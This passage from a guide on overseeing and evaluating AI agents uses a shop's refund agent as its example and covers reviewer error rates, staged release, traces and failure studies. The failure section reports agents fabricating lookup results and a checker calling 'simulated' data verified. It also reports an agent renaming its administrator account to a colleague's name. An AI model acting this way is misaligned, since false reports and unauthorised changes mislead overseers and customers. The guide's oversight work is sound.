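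The rule applies only to the group of runs the sample came from. If all 300 clean reviews were of unflagged runs, up to about 90 of the 9,000 unflagged runs could still be wrong, and the flagged runs need a separate estimate.

### How many errors reviewers miss

These calculations treat the reviewer's verdict as correct, but experiments suggest that people often accept wrong results from agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged finished runs by a web agent that used GPT-4o. They identified 39% of the wrong results as wrong when the display showed a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when it showed a summary with citations, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, so this ranking is tentative.

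Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. In an earlier test by the same researchers, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In 71 tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5.

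One of these tasks involved a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, but a targeted check produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

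Neither experiment tested people who review refunds for a living, and trained reviewers with access to the payment records may do much better. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises this field for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents as the agents work. For estimating a rate, the experiments support the more modest change of having reviewers work out the correct refund from the request, the policy and the records before they see what the agent did.

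### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Choi and colleagues also give a correction for imperfect reviewers. Let *d* be the share of wrong runs that reviewers call wrong, and *a* the share of correct runs that they call wrong by mistake. The share they report, *m*, is then a mixture of real errors and false alarms, and solving for the true rate *p* gives the correction:

$$m = d\,p + a\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{m-a}{d-a}$$

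If the shop's reviewers catch 80% of errors and wrongly fail 1% of correct runs, the reported 6.8% becomes

$$p = \frac{0.068 - 0.01}{0.80 - 0.01} \approx 7.3\%$$

and the interval widens to about 5.3–9.3%. If the reviewers caught only 40% of errors, roughly the share in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the corrected rate would be 14.9%.

To measure *d*, the shop can mix runs with a known error into the reviewers' normal work without telling them which ones. This takes a fair number of runs. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 known errors, the true share they catch could be anywhere from 67% to 89%. That uncertainty alone means the corrected rate could be anywhere from 6.6% to 8.8%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

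False alarms by reviewers matter most where errors are rare. Reviewers called 2% of the unflagged runs wrong, and a false-alarm rate of 1% would account for about half of that. A second person could remove most false alarms with little work by rechecking the 106 runs that reviewers called wrong. The shop should also hide the monitor's flags from reviewers, because the correction assumes that they check flagged and unflagged runs equally carefully, and they may look harder at a run they know was flagged.

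The same formula works for a model judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses it with error rates measured on examples that people have also labelled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few human labels with many from a judge. A judge can read all 10,000 runs, but people still have to label enough of them to measure the judge's error rates.

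Choi and colleagues calculated when using a model as a judge saves human work. They tested 56 pairs of models on text questions, with one model judging the other's answers. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs, and it never did so on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but measuring the judge's errors would have taken four times as many human labels as checking a random sample of answers directly. The questions were multiple-choice, and the calculation assumed ideal conditions for the judge. Random human review is therefore the better default for estimating a rate, with the judge used to flag individual runs.

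### Releasing an agent in stages

A new agent has no record in live use, so its operators have to collect one while limiting the damage from errors. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed start with agents that cannot make changes themselves. One agent writes bug reports but cannot change the production system, and another proposes actions that engineers then carry out. Teams also reported releasing agents to employees before customers, because errors do less harm among employees.

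In shadow running, the agent receives real requests and proposes actions, but the software doesn't carry them out. Staff handle the requests as usual, and the shop compares their actions with the agent's proposals. The agent has to see the records as they were before the staff acted, or it could copy their answer. When an action and a proposal differ, a reviewer decides which was right, since the staff member may have made the mistake. The reviewer should also check a random sample of cases where they match, because the agent and the staff member can both misread the same rule.

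Shadow running can't reveal everything. A refund that nobody sends doesn't trigger the hidden rules that a real one would. If a second step depends on the result of the first, the shop has to simulate that result. The customer also replies to the member of staff rather than to the agent.

The next stage is a small live share, such as 5% of requests chosen at random. If the shop gave the agent only easy requests at this point, the measured rate would not apply to the rest. Suppose that the shop will not accept an error rate of 2% or more. It could set this rule before it starts:

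- Review every live run until 600 are complete.
- Expand to 25% of requests if at most six are wrong.
- Return to shadow running as soon as a seventh error appears.
- Stop at once after any error above a set amount, such as 500 euros.

Leaving aside the last line, the chance of passing depends on how good the agent really is:

| True error rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% |
| 1% | 61% |
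| 2% | 4% |
| 3% | 0.1% |

An agent with a 5% error rate would typically reach its seventh error after about 140 runs, so an agent that bad wouldn't stay live for long. The shop can apply the same rule at 25% release and again at full release, checking a random sample of 600 runs instead of every run. If reviewers miss some errors, the limit has to be lower than six.

The rule doesn't work if the shop repeats the test until the agent passes. An agent with a 2% error rate has a 4% chance of passing once, but about a 20% chance of passing at least one of five attempts. Checking the results every day and expanding the agent's use at the first good result causes the same problem. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends monitoring with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate. These intervals are wider than ordinary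 ones, but the shop can check the results as often as it likes.

### Detecting a change after an update

A live error rate, like a test result, applies only to the configuration that produced it. Pan and colleagues found that newer models sometimes broke workflows built around an older one, so teams had to run the old model alongside the new one.

Running both versions for a while is also the best way to compare them. If the shop assigns requests to the old and new versions at random, a busy holiday week affects both equally. Comparing this month with last month would mix the effect of the update with that of the season. The software also has to record which model, prompt, tools and policy each run used, or nobody can trace a change to its cause.

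Detecting small changes by review takes many reviews. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 2% to 4%, the shop needs about 1,100 reviews of each version, compared with about 135 of each for a rise from 2% to 10%. Reconciliation can detect smaller changes because it covers every run. For example, a rise from 50 failures in 10,000 runs to 80 in 10,000 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The share of flagged runs is less reliable. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so they may not carry over from one agent to another. An updated agent that writes more confident closing messages might get fewer flags while making as many errors. Reviewers therefore need fresh samples of both flagged and unflagged runs after each update.

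A changed business rule affects the checks as well as the agent. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, it has to update the agent's instructions, the end-state check and the reviewers' guidelines together. Otherwise an agent that correctly refuses a refund on day 20 will fail the old check, and the error rate will seem to rise.

Performance can also change without any update by the shop, for instance if customers start asking for different things. Participants in NIST's workshops did not agree on how often to re-evaluate a system. A small weekly sample is a reasonable minimum. Suppose the shop reviews 50 random runs a week, its normal error rate is 2%, and it investigates whenever four or more are wrong. It will have about one false alarm a year. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the shop has a 75% chance of noticing in the first week. If the rate only doubles to 4%, the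 chance is about 14% in any given week, so the shop may not notice for a month or two.

### Splitting the results by task type

Because failures cluster by task, an overall rate can hide a problem or even move in the wrong direction. In this example, the agent gets worse at both of its tasks between March and April:

| | March: runs | March: wrong | April: runs | April: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
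| Refunds | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 9,500 | 190 (2%) |
| Exchanges | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |
| All | 10,000 | 280 (2.8%) | 10,000 | 270 (2.7%) |

The overall rate falls slightly because the shop handled fewer exchanges, which are the harder task. A manager who saw only the bottom row would miss that the error rate for refunds had doubled.

Splitting the results by task type also leaves a smaller sample for each type. If the shop spreads 500 reviews evenly over ten types, each gets 50, and finding no errors in those 50 shows only that the type's error rate is below about 6%. The shop can't measure every type precisely, so it should give more reviews to the types in which an error costs the most, such as large refunds. When it calculates the overall rate, it should weight each type's error rate by that type's number of live runs.

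## Handling a failed check and finding its cause

When a check fails, the team first has to limit the damage by stopping whatever depends on the result, finding out what actually changed and correcting it. The team then traces the cause and adds the case to its tests.

Suppose the lamp order also contained a chair for 70 euros, and the shop pays a 60-euro refund twice. The order is worth 150 euros, so the payment provider will accept both refunds. The shop has also let the agent choose its own idempotency keys.

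| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent requests the refund with key A. |
| 10:00:30 | The connection times out. |
| 10:00:40 | The agent searches for refunds on the order and finds none. |
| 10:00:50 | The agent sends a new request with key B, and the provider issues the refund. A check finds exactly one refund and passes. |
| 10:01:30 | The first request reaches the provider, which issues a second refund. |
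| 10:02:00 | The software checks again before it sends the confirmation, and finds two refunds. |

### Stopping the steps that depend on the refund

The software first holds every step that depends on the refund: confirming it to the customer, changing their loyalty points, exporting it to the accounts and closing the case. It also blocks both staff and agents from issuing further refunds on this order. Otherwise a colleague who notices the problem might try to fix it at the same time.

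If other orders show the same pattern, for instance after an update, the shop should pause the refund tool for every run until it knows why.

### Finding out what actually changed

The agent's own report doesn't help here because the agent has seen only one refund succeed. The software therefore retrieves every refund on the order from the payment provider, including each refund's amount, destination, status, key and time. It compares these with the shop's database and the messages the customer has already received.

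It should also count the requests. The shop's log contains two refund requests and the provider lists two refunds, so no request is missing. If the log contained three, the third could still reach the provider after a correction and make that correction wrong.

### Retry, reverse, compensate or hand over

A retry is appropriate when a change is missing, if a valid idempotency key protects the request or the first attempt definitely failed. If two refunds have already been issued, a retry would make the problem worse.

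A reversal undoes the change itself. The shop can roll back a database transaction that is still open, or cancel a pending refund if the provider allows it.

Compensation is a new action that offsets a change the shop can no longer undo. If both refunds have gone through, the shop can ask the customer to pay 60 euros back. Both refunds stay in the records, so the customer's bank statement will show two credits and a payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* links compensation to sagas, a method from 1980s database research that splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with an action that offsets it.

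Compensation can fail like any other write, so it needs its own approval, key and check. If the shop sends two payment requests, the customer may pay twice. Some effects can't be fully offset. After the shop sends a wrong confirmation, for example, it can only send a correction.

| What the records show | Response |
|---|---|
| No refund, and the earlier requests have failed for good | Retry |
| One refund, which the shop's database lists twice | Reverse the extra database entry |
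| Two refunds, one of which the provider can still cancel | Reverse that refund |
| Two completed refunds, one of them for another returned item | Correct nothing, but fix the check |
| Two completed refunds for the same lamp | Compensate, after a person has approved it |
| An unclear result, or a request that may still arrive | Keep the steps on hold and hand the case over |

In the example, both refunds have gone through, so a person has to decide whether to ask for the money back. The customer would have to agree to repay it, and the shop may prefer to write off the 60 euros. The handover should state the intended outcome, the refunds that exist, the steps on hold, anything still uncertain and the decision needed.

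The original end-state check cannot confirm the repair, because it requires exactly one refund and there will always be two. If the customer repays the money, the new condition is that refunds minus repayments equal 60 euros. If the shop writes it off, the check should look for the approved loss in the accounts.

Restoring the agent to a saved point before the refund would erase its memory of both requests but leave both refunds in place, so it might request a third. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites experiments in which restored agents repeated payments that had already gone through. A safer design keeps a log of lasting effects outside the agent and gives a restored agent the recorded result instead of sending the request again.

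### What the trace must contain

To find the cause, an engineer has to separate what the agent saw from what it did. That takes six kinds of information:

| The trace must contain | In the double refund |
|---|---|
| Each observation exactly as the agent received it | "Request timed out", then an empty list of refunds |
| The time and source of each observation | 10:00:30, from the shop's connection software; 10:00:40, from the provider's refund list |
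| The arguments the agent sent | Lamp, 60 euros, key A; then lamp, 60 euros, key B |
| The raw result of each call | None for the first request; "refund created" for the second |
| The agent's claim | "I have refunded 60 euros to your card" |
| The state that a separate check found later | Two refunds of 60 euros |

The observation can differ from the raw result. If the software shortens a long order before passing it to the model, the raw result may list the lamp even though the agent never saw it. An engineer with only the raw result would blame the model for a fault in the software.

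With all six, the engineer can ask four questions in order:

1. Was the observation true when the agent received it? If not, the source was wrong or out of date.
2. Does what the agent wrote next agree with the observation? If not, the agent misread it.
3. Do the arguments agree with what the agent wrote? If not, the reading was right and the action was wrong.
4. Did the tool do what the arguments requested? If not, the fault is in the tool.

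Suppose an agent refunds 20 euros for the lamp, although the order lookup gave its price as 60. If the agent wrote "the lamp costs 20 euros", it misread the order. If it wrote the correct price but then sent the mug's product code, it took the wrong action. The engineer can confirm the diagnosis by changing the suspected fact and running the step again, as in the paired tests before release.

In the double refund, the agent correctly observed that the first request had timed out and that the provider's list was empty. It wrongly concluded that the request had failed, which neither observation established. The fix is to have the software rather than the agent create the idempotency key, so that both requests carry the same one.

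### What OpenTelemetry records

Many teams collect traces with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines a common format for them. A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation with a start and an end.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes a span for a call to an agent, which can record the agent's name and version, the model and its settings, the number of tokens and the type of any error. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds a span for each tool call, with the tool's name and the call's identifier.

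Neither records arguments, results or messages by default, because these are often large or sensitive, so a team has to turn on that recording. With the default settings, the trace of the double refund would show two calls to the refund tool, their times and a timeout on the first, but not the amounts, the order being refunded or the two different keys.

Even with content switched on, some gaps remain:

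- The field for a tool's result applies only to successful calls. For a failed call, the engineer needs the model's input messages to see what the agent received, and the recording software may shorten or filter those.
- The two span types have no dedicated field for how old a fact was when the agent read it.
- They have none for the state that a later check found. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, the conventions do include a field for an evaluator's score and explanation, but OpenTelemetry doesn't carry out the evaluation.

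For live systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, with its own access rules, and putting a reference to it in the span. A shop could store the verified state in the same place under the same run identifier.

These conventions may change. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, they now have their own repository, and TrueFoundry describes them as still in development. The agent framework also has to support them, so the shop should inspect a few real traces before relying on them.

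An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Comparing the number of refund calls in the traces with the number of refunds at the provider would distinguish the two cases.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk systems could include an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that issues refunds. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

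### Where errors enter a run

An engineer should read a failed run from the beginning, because the first error may come long before the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks were questions the agents had to research. Claude, a language model, read each run in full and identified the earliest error that led to the final failure.

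Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection. In those, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the final failure was 67% of the run.

Of all 95 errors, 40 were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information. In another 25, the agent made something up, such as the result of a lookup that never took place. Only 10 came from misreading or ignoring an observation. The researchers found it harder to label the kind of error than to assign any other label, so the exact split is uncertain.

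In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent received the evidence but no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

In 34 runs, the agent responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses completely removed the wrong state. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agent returned to the same loop. A team that lets an agent continue after a failed check should therefore not just tell it to try again, but also give it the verified facts and specify which earlier conclusion they replace.

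Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would have made the same error again.

Restoring an agent's memory also does not undo changes the agent has made to the system, such as renaming an account. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the address of a code repository. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", then wrote to a different colleague and addressed him as Alex. The message header showed the real recipient, but the agent never used this information and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

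### When the software wrote the answer

Some of the failures came from crashes rather than from an agent's decision. The researchers searched the text of all 184 runs in Who&When for crashes. In 26 of the 58 runs by a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

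People had earlier labelled each run with the agent they held responsible for the failure. In 21 of the 25 runs, they named an agent other than the one whose request crashed, most often the web-browsing agent. A shop could also blame the wrong agent if its software sent a standard "Your refund is complete" message after a crash. The trace should therefore record which component wrote each message.

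Automated diagnosis is still unreliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results on Who&When in which the best method identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of runs and the step responsible in only 14.2%. An engineer can start from a model's suggestion, but someone has to confirm it.

### How much the failure study shows

The finding that no response removed the wrong state follows largely from the study's design. The researchers recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the failure, so an error the agents had fully repaired would not have qualified. The agents did repair some errors. In 11 runs, Claude placed the error later than the human labels did, mostly because the agents had corrected the mistake that people had marked.

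The researchers also did not study any successful runs. Agents may ignore contrary evidence just as often in runs that succeed, in which case ignoring it would do little to explain why runs fail. Claude judged that one proposed remedy, an independent checker with access to the unused evidence, could have caught the error in 74% of runs, but nobody reran the agents with such a checker. A sample of failures also cannot show how often the checker would have interrupted correct work.

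Claude's labels have had only limited checking, and no person independently repeated the annotation. The step Claude chose was within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs, but in only 45% of the longer ones. Perfect agreement wasn't possible because the two labels answer slightly different questions. The count of crashes is more reliable because it came from a text search.

The agents worked in test environments, and none of the 95 runs made a lasting change to an outside system. The study is useful evidence about where errors start, but it didn't test the recovery of a refund or any other lasting effect.

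### Adding the case to the tests

The double refund should become two tests:

| What happens to the first request | Correct result | What the test detects |
|---|---|---|
| It takes effect 90 seconds late | Exactly one refund | An agent that sends a second refund |
| It fails for good | Exactly one refund | An agent that never retries |

Both tests have to read the refunds again after the delay, because the live check at 10:00:50 passed too early. Each run should also start from the customer's request, not from the timeout, in case an earlier step contributed to the error.

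The team first runs the old version to confirm that it fails the test with the late request. If it passes every time, the test hasn't reproduced the fault. The team then runs the repaired version repeatedly. The team should also search past records for order lines with two refunds, since other customers may have received double payments that went undetected.

### Errors that agents correct themselves

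Agents correct many of their own errors during a run, such as clicking the wrong field or searching for the wrong order, but a refund that the shop has paid twice won't correct itself. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that used websites and desktop applications. The agents corrected 725 of the errors (52%) without help.

These corrections took a median of two steps in desktop tasks and three on websites, although some took up to 78. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66%. The rate on websites was 33%, but those runs came from a different model, and the researchers may have missed some corrections because they had no screenshots.

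These results are compatible with the failure study. Duan and colleagues included successful runs and counted every error they found, instead of looking only for the one that led to failure. The share of errors corrected averaged 72% in successful runs and 38% in unsuccessful ones. Their labels were also checked more thoroughly, because three researchers reviewed every label the models proposed.

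Correcting one error is not enough to complete the task:

| Errors the agent corrected | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

The comparison shows that the end-state check is still needed after a visible recovery. It doesn't prove that correcting errors caused the higher completion rate, since easier tasks may allow both correction and completion.

### The cost of stopping too early

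At the rates Duan and colleagues found, if a shop handed a case to a person at every error, about half of the handovers would interrupt an agent that would have recovered. Each handover takes up an employee's time and makes the customer wait. It may also leave work half done, for example when the provider has issued a refund but the order does not show it.

Waiting has a cost too. Let *H* be the cost of a handover, *r* the chance that the agent recovers within the time allowed, and *D* the extra harm if it doesn't. Stopping at once costs *H*. Waiting costs nothing if the agent recovers and *H* + *D* if it fails to, so waiting is cheaper on average when

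$$(1-r)(H+D) < H \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad D < \frac{r}{1-r}\,H$$

On desktop tasks, agents corrected 55% of errors, and at least half of those corrections took two steps or fewer, so the chance of recovery within two steps is roughly 27% or more. If a handover costs 5 euros, waiting two steps is worthwhile as long as the extra harm stays below about 1.85 euros.

Two more lookups cost far less than that, while a wrong 60-euro refund costs far more. So after an error, the shop can block the agent's writes at once but let it keep reading for a few steps. If the agent hasn't recovered by then, a person takes over.

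A program might be able to decide when to let an agent correct its own error and when to intervene. Duan and colleagues built one that predicts from the last few steps whether the agent will recover. Depending on the model, it identified 59–75% of the errors that the agent did not correct. About 30% of its warnings were false alarms, where intervention would have been unnecessary.

The tests covered only the predictions, not whether intervening helped. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which the same intervention rescued some runs and disrupted others. A team should compare completed tasks and wrong outcomes with and without the interventions before relying on a program that intervenes based on such predictions.
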